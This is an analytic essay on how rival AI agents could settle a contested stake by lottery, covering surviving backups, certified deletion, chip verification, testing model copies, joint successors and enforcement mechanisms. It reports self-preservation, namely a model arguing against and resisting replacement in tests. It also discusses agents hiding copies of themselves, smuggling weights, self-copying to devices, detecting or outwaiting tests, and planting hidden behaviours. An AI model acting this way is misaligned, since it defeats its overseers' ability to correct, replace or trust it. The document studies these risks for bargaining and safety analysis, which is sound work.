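A surviving copy lets the developer back out of a loss even if the changed agent is sincere and doesn't know the copy exists. The developer may keep the old version out of habit, enter the draw in good faith, and notice only after losing that it can easily go back. A needs to know whether the whole party is bound, but inspecting the agent's behaviour, code or weights can reveal only whether the agent is sincere. A sincere agent will pass every such test whatever its party does later.

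### Who might keep a copy

The developer is the most obvious party to keep an unmodified copy, but a government could take one without the developer's knowledge, and the agent itself might save one before it changes. Under the agent's old values, a hidden copy that takes over after a loss is worth 65, the same as pretending to have changed and not being caught.

Some models have resisted replacement in tests. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 was to be taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. An agent that rewrites its values faces a similar replacement, and has a further reason to resist because the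 old version might win the stake. These scenarios don't show that a model would or could hide a copy of itself.

The changed agent may be willing to help A find a hidden copy, depending on how it was changed. An agent that now cares about its rival's goal wants the copy found, but one that has only a penalty for fighting may not mind if an older version fights. This may be true even if the penalty covers any successor the agent builds, because the copy was made before the penalty existed. The penalty should therefore also apply if the agent helps an old copy or fails to report one, though the agent can report only the copies it knows about.

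### Why developers keep old versions

An old model is easy to keep. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model for the public costs much more than storing it, so developers regularly withdraw old models from service, but they can do this without deleting the weights.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to offer past models again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired that model on January 5,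 2026, but still offers it to paying users. The company doesn't promise to do the same for every model.

AI developers also bring old models back because customers want them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), the company withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, restored it after some subscribers asked for more time, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI kept its retired ChatGPT models available through its API, which lets other programs call them.

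Some people want labs to change how they retire models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that ignoring this damages their alignment. Others think that preserving weights can be dangerous. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's commitment, quotes Olle Häggström, who co-wrote the paper with Miller on agents that change their own goals. If a lab discovered that a model already in use had extremely dangerous abilities, he argues, keeping the weights could be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. Labs take the risk of theft seriously. On November 30, 2026, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was setting up new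 computing systems to protect its weights better.

A policy like Anthropic's would conflict with the lottery, because if B's developer has promised to preserve every model it has put to serious use, it can't also promise A to delete the version from before the change. Developers also keep old versions for reasons unrelated to any lottery, so A learns little about B's intentions from finding one.

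The parties could get around this by agreeing that each will declare all its old versions, encrypt them and split the key, so that neither side can open the files alone. B's developer would still have the old models in encrypted form, and any undeclared copy that A found would be clear evidence of a breach. But A still wouldn't know whether B had declared every copy.

### Can a party prove that it deleted something?

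B can't prove that no copy of ordinary data survives. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, contrast an encrypted file with a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a locked safe without the key and he later returns it, she knows that he can no longer get at the contents. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, he may have kept a copy, which he could read if he ever got the key. Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, likewise note that nothing can stop a server from keeping an encrypted file in memory forever.

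Confirming deletion can be hard even on one device. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to check that a flash memory chip has erased data is to read every physical block, which takes an enormous amount of time and money. Even that check would not rule out a copy on another device.

There are two partial exceptions. One involves filling a device's whole memory, and the other uses quantum physics.

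### Filling the memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) deals with small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might contain malicious code. Rather than search for the code, the checker sends the device enough random data to fill all of its memory, and the device sends the same data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that can return all of it has no room left for anything else.

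Sending everything back is slow, so the device can instead reply with a short code that it calculates from the data using a key. The key is the last part of the random data to arrive, so the device has to store everything else until then. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived, without storing it. Sending the random data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about 59 seconds.

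The device can also save time by calculating the code from a random sample of its memory blocks. If the memory has 5,120 blocks and the device failed to store 51 of them, checking 512 blocks will detect this about 99.4 percent of the time by Perito and Tsudik's formula, though the paper prints 99.94. A hidden AI model would be much easier to detect than a small piece of malicious code. If it took up half the memory, checking ten blocks would detect it 99.9 percent of the time.

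This method has three requirements that would be hard to meet in a lottery:

- The checker must know how much memory the device has. If B secretly adds a memory chip, it can store the random data there and keep the old agent where it was. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and they note that this kind of software check is impossible otherwise.
- The device must have no outside help, since it could otherwise send the random data to another computer and ask for it back. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, relax this condition. Their three methods require only that communication with the helper be relatively slow. That could be reasonable for a sensor, but computers in a data centre have very fast connections to each other.
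- The device has to give up everything it stores. B's machines hold a great deal besides old agents, so B would have to move whatever it wanted to keep, and A would have to inspect that too. Filling 100 petabytes of storage at 100 gigabytes per second would take about 12 days.

Even if B met all three, the proof would cover only the machines that A had checked, and B could keep an unmodified copy of the agent on a drive elsewhere.

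### Certified deletion with quantum states

Broadbent and Islam show that a recipient can prove deletion if the sender encodes the message in qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. It works roughly like this:

1. Alice prepares a row of qubits. Each carries a random bit written in one of two ways, and only she knows which. Anyone who reads a qubit the wrong way gets a random answer and destroys the original bit.
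2. She scrambles the message with the bits that she wrote the first way, and sends Bob the qubits and the scrambled message.
3. To delete the message, Bob reads every qubit the second way and sends Alice the results.
4. Alice checks the results for the qubits that she wrote the second way. If they are right, Bob has almost certainly destroyed the bits that he would need to unscramble the message.

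Bob can't copy the qubits first, because in general nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Even if he later gets Alice's key, he can't recover the message. The certificate he sends her is an ordinary string of bits, and the scheme needs only devices that can prepare and measure single qubits.

The drawback for the lottery is that Bob must not have the key until he has deleted the message. Broadbent and Islam point out that if he has both the key and the qubits, he can read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a convincing proof of deletion. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) finds a similar weakness in a later type of scheme, where a dishonest receiver can steal the secret and still produce a valid certificate. B trained its old agent on its own computers and has been running it, so B has had the weights in readable form and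 may have made an ordinary copy at any time.

Later work has removed some of the other limits. The original scheme worked only once and required the two sides to share a secret key. Bartusek and Khurana found a general way to add certified deletion to many kinds of encryption, including kinds that allow calculations on encrypted data. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) lets anyone check the certificate and keeps the encrypted message's size proportional to the original's, which would matter for a file as large as an AI model. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets the sender use ordinary messages to encrypt data on someone else's quantum computer. However, nobody can delete the record of those messages, which contains enough information to work out the encoded state, so the guarantee probably can't hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

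None of this helps if B already has a readable copy. It would be more useful for an agent B had never been able to read, such as one A lent to B. *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) mentions a scheme by Ananth and La Placa for leasing software, in which the borrower must return a quantum-encoded program and the owner checks it. Today's quantum computers can't run a large neural network this way. Even if they could, B would need to have trained its old agent in this form from the start.

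### When a backup is harmless

A backup copy can't fight until someone runs it and gives it the resources to do so. An unmodified loser fights only if its chance of winning is above c/V, which is 0.2 in the running example. Without resources, a copy's chance is well below that.

A copy's resources depend mostly on who kept it. If the developer restores the old agent after the draw, the old agent has everything B has and an even chance of winning, so it will fight. If the agent hid the copy before being changed, the changed agent still controls B's resources, so the hidden copy has only what it can steal, and the changed agent may help A stop it.

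A hidden copy might fight at worse odds than 0.2 because it has little to lose. It doesn't own B's machines or territory, so their destruction may not matter to it. But A can tolerate such an attack. Suppose A is certain that a hidden copy will attack if A wins the draw, that the attack will cost A 20, and that the copy's chance of winning is p. A then averages half of 80 − 100p, since it gets nothing when it loses the draw. If p is 0.1, A averages 35, which is more than the 30 from fighting at the start. A prefers the draw as long as

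**p < c/V,**

which is the same condition as before. Below 0.2, an old agent that bears the usual cost won't attack, and if one attacks anyway, A is still better off for having held the draw.

A copy that starts with nothing could gain resources later. Scripps News mentions that AI models breached other companies during testing in 2026, and a copy might take over computers in a similar way. Anthropic has reported that small AI models may be able to copy themselves onto consumer devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens within months. A small model on an oven is very unlikely to win a fight over anything important, but it would be hard to find and could wait for a better opportunity. The threshold is also much lower when a fight costs less. At a cost of 2, a copy with a 3 percent chance of winning is dangerous.

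### Counting a rival's computers

If A can't rule out a backup, it can try to ensure that B has no spare computers to run it on. Suppose A has 100,000 chips, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the chips involved. An old agent would need 25,000 hidden chips to have a 20 percent chance of winning. If a fight cost 2, it would need only about 2,040, and if a fight cost 0.1, only about 100. So A can miss thousands of chips when fighting is very destructive, but hardly any when it isn't.

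*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes ways states could keep track of each other's chips. Inspectors from both sides could monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre, especially AI chips. The paper rates this as highly feasible within two years, since the existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors could also install their own cameras inside to check that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. Some checks are harder if a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

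These methods would help A count the chips in the data centres it knew about, but A would need attestation or something similar to learn what the chips were running. The methods also would not stop B from moving the old agent elsewhere. The paper says that joint monitoring of network traffic may be desirable because it can reduce the risk of someone improperly moving weights, but leaves the subject out of its scope. This is a serious gap for the lottery because, although cameras might catch someone carrying out a rack of chips, B could send a 140-gigabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under two minutes.

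One proposal is for A to keep B's spare chips busy. Suppose B has 100,000 chips and the inspected agent needs 60,000. A could regularly send B enough puzzles to occupy the other 40,000. The puzzles would be hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that produces a particular hash. As long as correct answers keep arriving on time, B should have no chips left to run an old agent on.

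B could get around this in several ways. If it could secretly solve the puzzles 10 percent faster, it would have about 3,600 chips to spare. If it had exaggerated the needs of the inspected agent, which really required only 50,000 chips, it would have 10,000 to spare. Either surplus would be enough for a backup to fight if a fight cost 2, but not if it cost 20. A also has to know B's total number of chips, because the puzzles don't occupy chips that A hasn't counted.

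The puzzles also use electricity and tie up chips that B could use to earn money or defend itself against other rivals. This might be acceptable for a few hours while the parties check each other, or if a strong party could impose it on a weak one, but the parties to a lottery are roughly equal. The winner could stop solving puzzles right after the draw, since its own backups are no threat to the loser. The loser would have to continue until fighting was no longer worthwhile, about eight months in the earlier example. The loser could stop at any time, but the winner would notice and have some time to prepare for an attack.

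### Adding up the risks

A has to combine the risk of a backup with the risks from the earlier sections. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B faked the change, a 5 percent chance that someone will undo it, and a 30 percent chance that an unmodified copy survives and B will use it. These figures are invented, but the backup risk is the largest because it is the hardest to check. If the three are independent, the chance that B is unbound is

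**1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.37.**

If a fight costs 20, A should still accept the draw, since it can tolerate up to a 57 percent chance that an unmodified copy survives and would average about 37. If a surprise attack by the copy would take everything, the limit is 40 percent and A would gain very little by accepting. If a fight costs 10, the limit is 33 percent and A should refuse.

Better inspection of the agent would hardly change this. If A could reduce the chance that the change was fake from 5 percent to 1 percent, the total would fall only from 37 to 34 percent. Even if A could be sure that the change was real and lasting, the total would still be 30 percent. Halving the risk of a backup, however, would lower the total to 23 percent. A might do this without finding more copies, by making sure that half of the surviving copies would have less than a 20 percent chance of winning a fight.

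The three risks are probably not independent. A dishonest party needs only one way to cheat, so a B that has kept a backup has no reason to fake the change as well. If no two of the risks ever occur together, the total is 40 percent. If every party that would fake or undo the change also keeps a backup, the total is 30 percent.

A bigger problem is that B decides whether to keep a backup, so the threshold for detecting a pretender applies here too. A B that cares only about the stake will keep one if A has less than a 43 percent chance of finding it before the draw, or less than 92 percent if a fight costs 2. In that case A should refuse to draw. A figure of 30 percent makes sense only if A has some other reason to think B might not keep a backup, such as a real chance that an employee would reveal it.

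### Testing many copies

Copying also helps A, because A can stage a lost draw for many copies of B's changed agent and see whether any of them attacks. A single agent tested repeatedly could remember earlier tests and learn what they looked like. Copies that start from the same file don't remember each other's tests, and A can run hundreds of them at once.

If the agent can't tell a staged loss from a real one, it has to behave the same way in both. Suppose A stages N losses and refuses to draw if any copy attacks, and the agent attacks after any loss with probability x. By its old values, its average payoff is

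**30 + (1 − x)^N × (20 + 15x).**

An agent that never attacks gets 50. With only one staged loss, an agent that attacks 10 percent of the time gets 49.35, and any higher rate makes it worse off still. One test is therefore enough to deter a calculating agent, because attacking gains it 15 on average if A never catches it, and being caught costs it 20. In general, writing f for the fight payoff, the number of tests needed is

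**N ≥ f/(2c).**

That is 12 concessions if a fight costs 2 and 250 if it costs 0.1. The larger numbers calculated earlier, 38 and about 750, were for an agent that might fight without weighing the chance of being caught. Training that went wrong could produce such an agent, so A should probably run the larger number anyway, since copies make this easy.

The earlier objection that an agent may recognise a test applies here too. The parties could make the test harder to recognise by giving the real agent its news in the same restricted form as the copies. But the winner's defences and the rest of the world would also have to seem real, which may take a lot of computing power. Clifton suggests that simulating very complex agents in various situations, though computationally demanding, may be the only way to learn how willing they are to fight.

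An agent could also pass the tests by waiting to attack. If each test covers one simulated day, an agent that always waits a week will never fail. In the earlier example, the loser's chance of winning halves every six months, so waiting a month lowers it only from 50 to about 45 percent, and a fight is still worth about 25. A could have the simulation skip ahead by months, but A would then have to invent months of plausible events. The real agent will also have new experiences after the draw, and A can't test their effects in advance.

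B may be reluctant to hand over copies, because A could study them for weaknesses, practise fighting them, or extract B's secrets. If this raised A's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 60 percent, A's payoff from fighting would rise to 40 and B's would fall to 20. Clifton suggests that agents could limit what they reveal by having their copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. The parties could do this on computers they had built and sealed together. The copies would have to be erased afterwards. Perito and Tsudik's method could work here, because both sides would know how much memory the machines had and could cut them off from outside help.

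These tests apply only to the agent that B supplied and don't predict what an unmodified copy would do. A could ask B to run copies of the modified agent on all its machines to look for the old version, but B's developer could shut those copies down. A can't copy the developer, or the government behind it, and put them through a staged loss.

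## Could the parties settle without verifying each other's values?

A can test copies of B's agent but not B's developer or government, so it may prefer an arrangement that depends less on their intentions. The parties could build an agent together and let it decide, make promises that anyone can check afterward, or arrange things so that the loser would gain nothing by fighting. Each option requires A to know something about B, though not what B's agent wants.

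### Building a joint successor

A joint successor is a new agent that both parties design, build while observing each other, and then allow to act for both. The idea dates to at least July 2008, when Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that could either trade or merge. The comparison appeared in *trade or merge?*, an email to the SL4 mailing list. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai thought merging, by which he meant something like creating a third AI, might suit AIs much better than companies. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, also predicts that AIs will merge by combining their utility functions. It dates the discussion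 to at least 2009, a year after Dai's email.

The plan usually has four steps:

1. The agents agree on a design, using any means of communication.
2. They build the new agent in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
4. The old agents shut down.

For a lottery, the parties would also have to write the draw into the successor's design. A successor that only maximised a weighted sum of their goals wouldn't draw lots. With weights of 51 and 49 percent, it would give the stake to the same party every time.

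The best argument for this method is that it uses neutral ground, where neither side has more control than the other. When A inspects B's agent, B controls the machine and the files, and has a lot to gain by deceiving A. On neutral ground, neither side has to reveal an agent full of its own secrets, either. The successor can also be much simpler than the agents it replaces, since it only has to run a draw and guard a stake. Both sides can read it if it is a short program. Watching its construction is less useful if it is a neural network, because one side could plant a hidden behaviour through the training data it supplies.

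One objection to a joint successor is that the same distrust returns, because B could secretly build another agent or fail to shut down the old one. Defenders of the plan answer that the successor, with both sides' resources, would outcompete any remaining agent. This is true only if the parties hand over enough. Suppose each starts with 100 units of force, a side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of all the force involved, and the successor supports whoever wins the draw. If the loser's expected harm from fighting equals 20 percent of the prize's value, it will concede only if its share is at most 20 percent, so each party has to hand over at least 60 units. If the harm equals 2 percent, each has to hand over at least 96.

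A also has to know how much B started with. If both hand over 80 units and a fight costs 20, B can hide up to 25 more units and still gain nothing by fighting. If a fight costs 2, the limit is only about 4, even if both hand over everything they have declared. A joint successor therefore works well against a rival that wants to cheat but can't hide much.

The transfer itself need not be a major problem, as long as the successor sides with whichever party keeps to the schedule. If B stops after each party has given 20 units, it has 80 against A's 80 and the successor's 40. B's payoff from fighting has then fallen from 30 to 20, and it falls further with each step. The process therefore doesn't unravel from the end, as gradual changes in values can.

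The settlement also has to specify who may alter the successor. If either developer can retrain it or switch it off alone, the loser's developer will do so after the draw. If neither can, both have given up control to an agent they may have built badly. Requiring both developers' consent to any change would stop the loser's developer from acting alone, but the winner's developer would then have reason to refuse even a necessary repair.

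States might prefer to merge a few functions at a time. Forethought points to the European Union, whose early members gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in some cases, currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. It also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. Such arrangements would give each side more to lose by fighting over the stake, but they wouldn't settle who gets it.

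### Promises that anyone can check afterward

The parties could make promises about their observable actions instead of creating a new agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* favors this over giving a representative altered goals, because a rival would need to see a great deal of how the representative makes decisions to believe in those goals. According to the paper, this is sometimes possible, but apparently not when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome. A promise about actions avoids this problem because others can check afterward whether it was kept. The penalty for breaking it would be a damaged reputation or a court judgment. The paper adds that an outside enforcer can hardly enforce a promise if it can't observe a breach.

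The paper looks for safe Pareto improvements, changes to a dispute that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been, however the dispute would otherwise have ended. In its main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Part of the seaway lies in each country's territory, but most is disputed. Each country decides whether to claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and whether to send its navy or just make an announcement. A country that claims everything while the other claims only the disputed part provokes international outrage and gets a payoff of −10. Both therefore claim only the disputed part, but it is uncertain whether either will send its navy.

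The countries then agree to play a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words do nothing by themselves, but the countries have promised to respond to each combination in a particular way:

| What they write | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it | What they have promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 | Share control with a 20 percent chance; otherwise toss a fair coin for the whole seaway |
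| One "navy", one "announcement" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 | Draw lots for the whole seaway, with a two-thirds chance for the country that wrote "navy" |
| Both "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 | Toss a fair coin between sharing control and going to war |

If the parties draw lots for the whole seaway, the winner sends its navy to claim all of it, while the loser only announces a matching claim. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, for a total of 7. The total is only 5 when one of them takes just the disputed part, and most of the improvement comes from this difference.

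Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The countries therefore face the same choice on a different scale, and the paper assumes that they will choose the same way. If so, neither is worse off with the token game, whatever they would have done without it. (The paper lists −5.5 for the case where both write "navy", but its own rule and the fair coin in the table both give −4.) The countries need only a coin that neither can rig, such as a public random event, and nobody has to know how either country decides.

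The agreement could break down after the coin toss. The country that loses the draw for the whole seaway is supposed to announce a full claim and accept −1. If it claims only the disputed part, the winner looks like the aggressor and the loser gets 10. The loser will therefore keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 11. The paper assumes that the countries keep their promises, so it shows how to find a good agreement but leaves enforcement to a court or to concern for reputation.

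Token games also add little to a lottery for an indivisible stake. In the running example, both parties will fight without an agreement, so a simple promise to draw lots already improves on the result. Suppose instead that a fight costs each side 60, so that it is worth −10. A party that is sure its rival will fight would then rather concede, and there are two possible outcomes, each giving one side everything and the other nothing. Neither outcome can be made better for one side without hurting the other. The paper proves that when a two-player dispute has two such outcomes, no token game of the seaway kind can help. A's payoffs of 100 and 0 would have to stay the same. A rule that multiplies by one number and adds another can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it leaves them all unchanged, so the −10 from a fight would stay too.

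For the lottery, the useful part of the paper is the checkable promise backed by a penalty of at least 30. This would work better against an open attack than against secret sabotage, which is harder to detect.

### Settling by a simulated war

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives the example of the kind of lottery Powell described, with the same odds as the war it replaces. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AIs, describes a similar arrangement in its research agenda. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result.

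Simulating the war could help parties who disagree about the odds, which a plain lottery can't do. They would still have to agree on the simulation's inputs, which might mean revealing weapons they want to keep secret. The loser of the simulation would also have the same reason to start a real war as the loser of a lottery.

DiGiovanni and colleagues handle this by assuming that every commitment is perfectly credible, for instance because the agents can see each other's source code. Their main result is that agents then have reason to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone than any efficient deal. This guarantees little in the running example, where each party's worst efficient deal gives it nothing and a fight is worth 30. The result matters more when a fight would be worse than surrender.

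Making failure less harmful can also make bargaining harder. A party that knows the worst case is only a simulated war may refuse an even draw and hold out for 69 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants each party to be able to check that the other isn't demanding more than it otherwise would have. This is hard to check because it concerns what an agent would have done in different circumstances. The Center is looking into whether an agent could avoid this check by giving its successor a new goal and letting the successor bargain. Rivals would then only need to verify the new goal, but that would again mean verifying values.

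### Contracts and deposits

A contract can remove the loser's temptation to attack by making an attacker pay a penalty. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models use contracts and three other aids to cooperation. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. To form a contract, each player proposed payments that depended on what the players did. The players then voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they accepted it.

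The results below use a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). The right-hand column shows results for a simulated population of users who kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Aid to cooperation | All models paired equally | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Each player sees a new partner's record | 23 to 32 | Not measured |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59 | 99 |
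| Players can let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 70 | 100 |
| Players agree on payments | 80 | 100 |

Without any aid, all the newer models defected almost every time. With contracts, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time in most of the games. The contracts were weakest in the Trust Game, which is probably the closest of the four to a lottery, because one player has to rely on the other to give something up. Most models' proposals there made cooperation a stable choice only 50 to 67 percent of the time, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so 83 percent of the time.

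Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, also found that language-model agents cooperated better when they negotiated their own contracts than when they used ordinary trading. Their game combines bargaining with moving toward a goal, and their contracts ranged from computer code to plain language that someone has to interpret. Code would suit a lottery better, because the loser has an incentive to interpret plain language in its own favour.

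Both studies test whether agents can reach a good agreement, but neither tests whether anyone can enforce it. In *CoopEval*, the game makes the payments and no player can refuse once the contract is in force, but two powerful rivals have no such mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that players often can't transfer value to each other, for example when someone is emotionally attached to an item.

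A deposit might get around the second difficulty. Each party would leave something it valued with an outside holder and forfeit it if it attacked after losing the lottery. The deposit has to matter to its owner but can be worthless to the winner. A deposit worth 30 is enough if the attacker is certain to lose it, but it would have to be worth 60 if the attacker could take it back by winning the fight, or if there were only an even chance of proving who had attacked. A doesn't need to know anything about B's agent, but it has to know what the deposit is worth to B and that B can't reach it.

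### Machines that punish a breach

The parties could also use Forethought's idea of AI systems that damage their own side if it breaks the deal. This resembles a penalty inside the agent, but puts the penalty in a separate system that could be much simpler. For instance, such a system could cut the power to B's data centres if B's forces moved toward the stake.

The damage has to be worth at least 30 to B. Making it much larger would deter a B that was unsure whether the system would work, but not a B that had secretly disabled it. A therefore has to know that the system works, that it will detect an attack, and that B can't switch it off first. Forethought adds that such a system may seem too strange or untested for human leaders to accept.

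Alternatively, the system could punish the other side for a breach. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but imagines AI systems that respond in proportion to small breaches. In a lottery, the winner's system would retaliate against a loser that attacked, even if retaliating no longer benefited the winner.

One advantage of retaliation over value rewriting is that the evidence after the draw comes from the winner, which wants the loser to believe it, rather than from the loser. But an agent could use the same system to threaten a rival that had never agreed to a draw. The system's rules would therefore have to limit retaliation to breaches of a fair draw, and the rival would want to check those rules.

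Forethought's other proposal is for both sides to build a third force, controlled by AI systems they designed together, to enforce the deal. With the earlier figures, an enforcer that backed the winner would need 300 units of force to reduce the loser's share to 20 percent, three times what either party has. If fighting reduced the loser's payoff by 2, the enforcer would need 4,800 units. Even if a third party could safely hold this much power, handing over some of their existing forces would take the parties far fewer resources than creating a new force that outweighs them.

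In the past, nobody could build such an enforcer, partly because one side might capture it. Forethought thinks AI could help, because the parties could in principle make the enforcer's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. The retraining experiments described earlier give little reason for confidence in this, at least for a neural network whose weights one side can access. The two sides would have to guard the enforcer's computers jointly.

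### A quick handover

The parties might not need an enforcer if the winner could secure the stake before the loser had time to attack. As before, the loser's chance of winning a fight would have to fall to 20 percent, or to 2 percent if a fight costs 2.

This works better for some stakes than others. If the stake is control of a computer system, the parties could arrange for the draw to cancel the loser's access and give the winner the only working key. Territory takes much longer to secure. If the winner needs a month to build defences and the loser still has a 50 percent chance of winning a fight at the start of that month, the loser will attack at once. The defences would have to be ready before the draw, when neither side knows who will need them.

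Strong defences also give each party a reason to seize the stake before the draw. If whoever holds the stake is safe, a party that seizes it early can expect its rival to give up. Seizing it is then worth about 100, compared with 50 from the lottery. The stake therefore has to stay out of both parties' reach until the draw is over, and both have to be able to see that it is out of reach.

The parties could instead make fighting worse for both. Forethought mentions the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side stayed vulnerable. If each party left itself open to 50 in damage from a fight instead of 20, a lottery loser with even odds of winning the fight would have no reason to attack. Each party would have to check that the other hasn't secretly built defences, and an accidental fight would be much more destructive.

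### What each method requires the parties to observe

| Method | What each party has to observe | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value rewriting | What the rival's agent will do after losing, and that this agent stays unchanged and in charge | A hidden motive, later retraining or an old copy |
| Joint successor | How the new agent works, and how much force the rival has kept | Undeclared forces or another agent |
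| Promise with an outside penalty | Whether the loser attacks, and what a breach would cost it | Secret sabotage |
| Contract with a deposit | What the deposit is worth to the rival, who holds it, and who attacked | A way for the rival to get it back |
| System that punishes its own side | That the system works and its owner can't disable it | A bypass |
| System that retaliates | The rival's ability and settled intention to retaliate | A bluff |
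| Joint enforcer | The enforcer's goals and strength, and who can reach its computers | Capture by one side |
| Quick handover | Both sides' forces, the winner's defences, and the stake before the draw | Undeclared forces or an early seizure |

With a joint successor or a quick handover, an old copy of B's agent would control only what B had left. If that was little enough, A could ignore the copy.

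The parties can also combine methods, as Forethought suggests for agreements between states, so that no single method has to be sufficient on its own. Suppose the winner's defences reduce the loser's chance of winning a fight only from 50 to 35 percent, and the loser has left a deposit worth 15. Neither would prevent a fight alone, but together they bring the loser's expected gain from fighting to 35 − 20 − 15 = 0. If A isn't sure that it has counted all of B's forces or valued the deposit correctly, it can also ask B to rewrite its agent's values. A penalty of 10 inside the agent would then cover an error that would otherwise require a penalty of 30.
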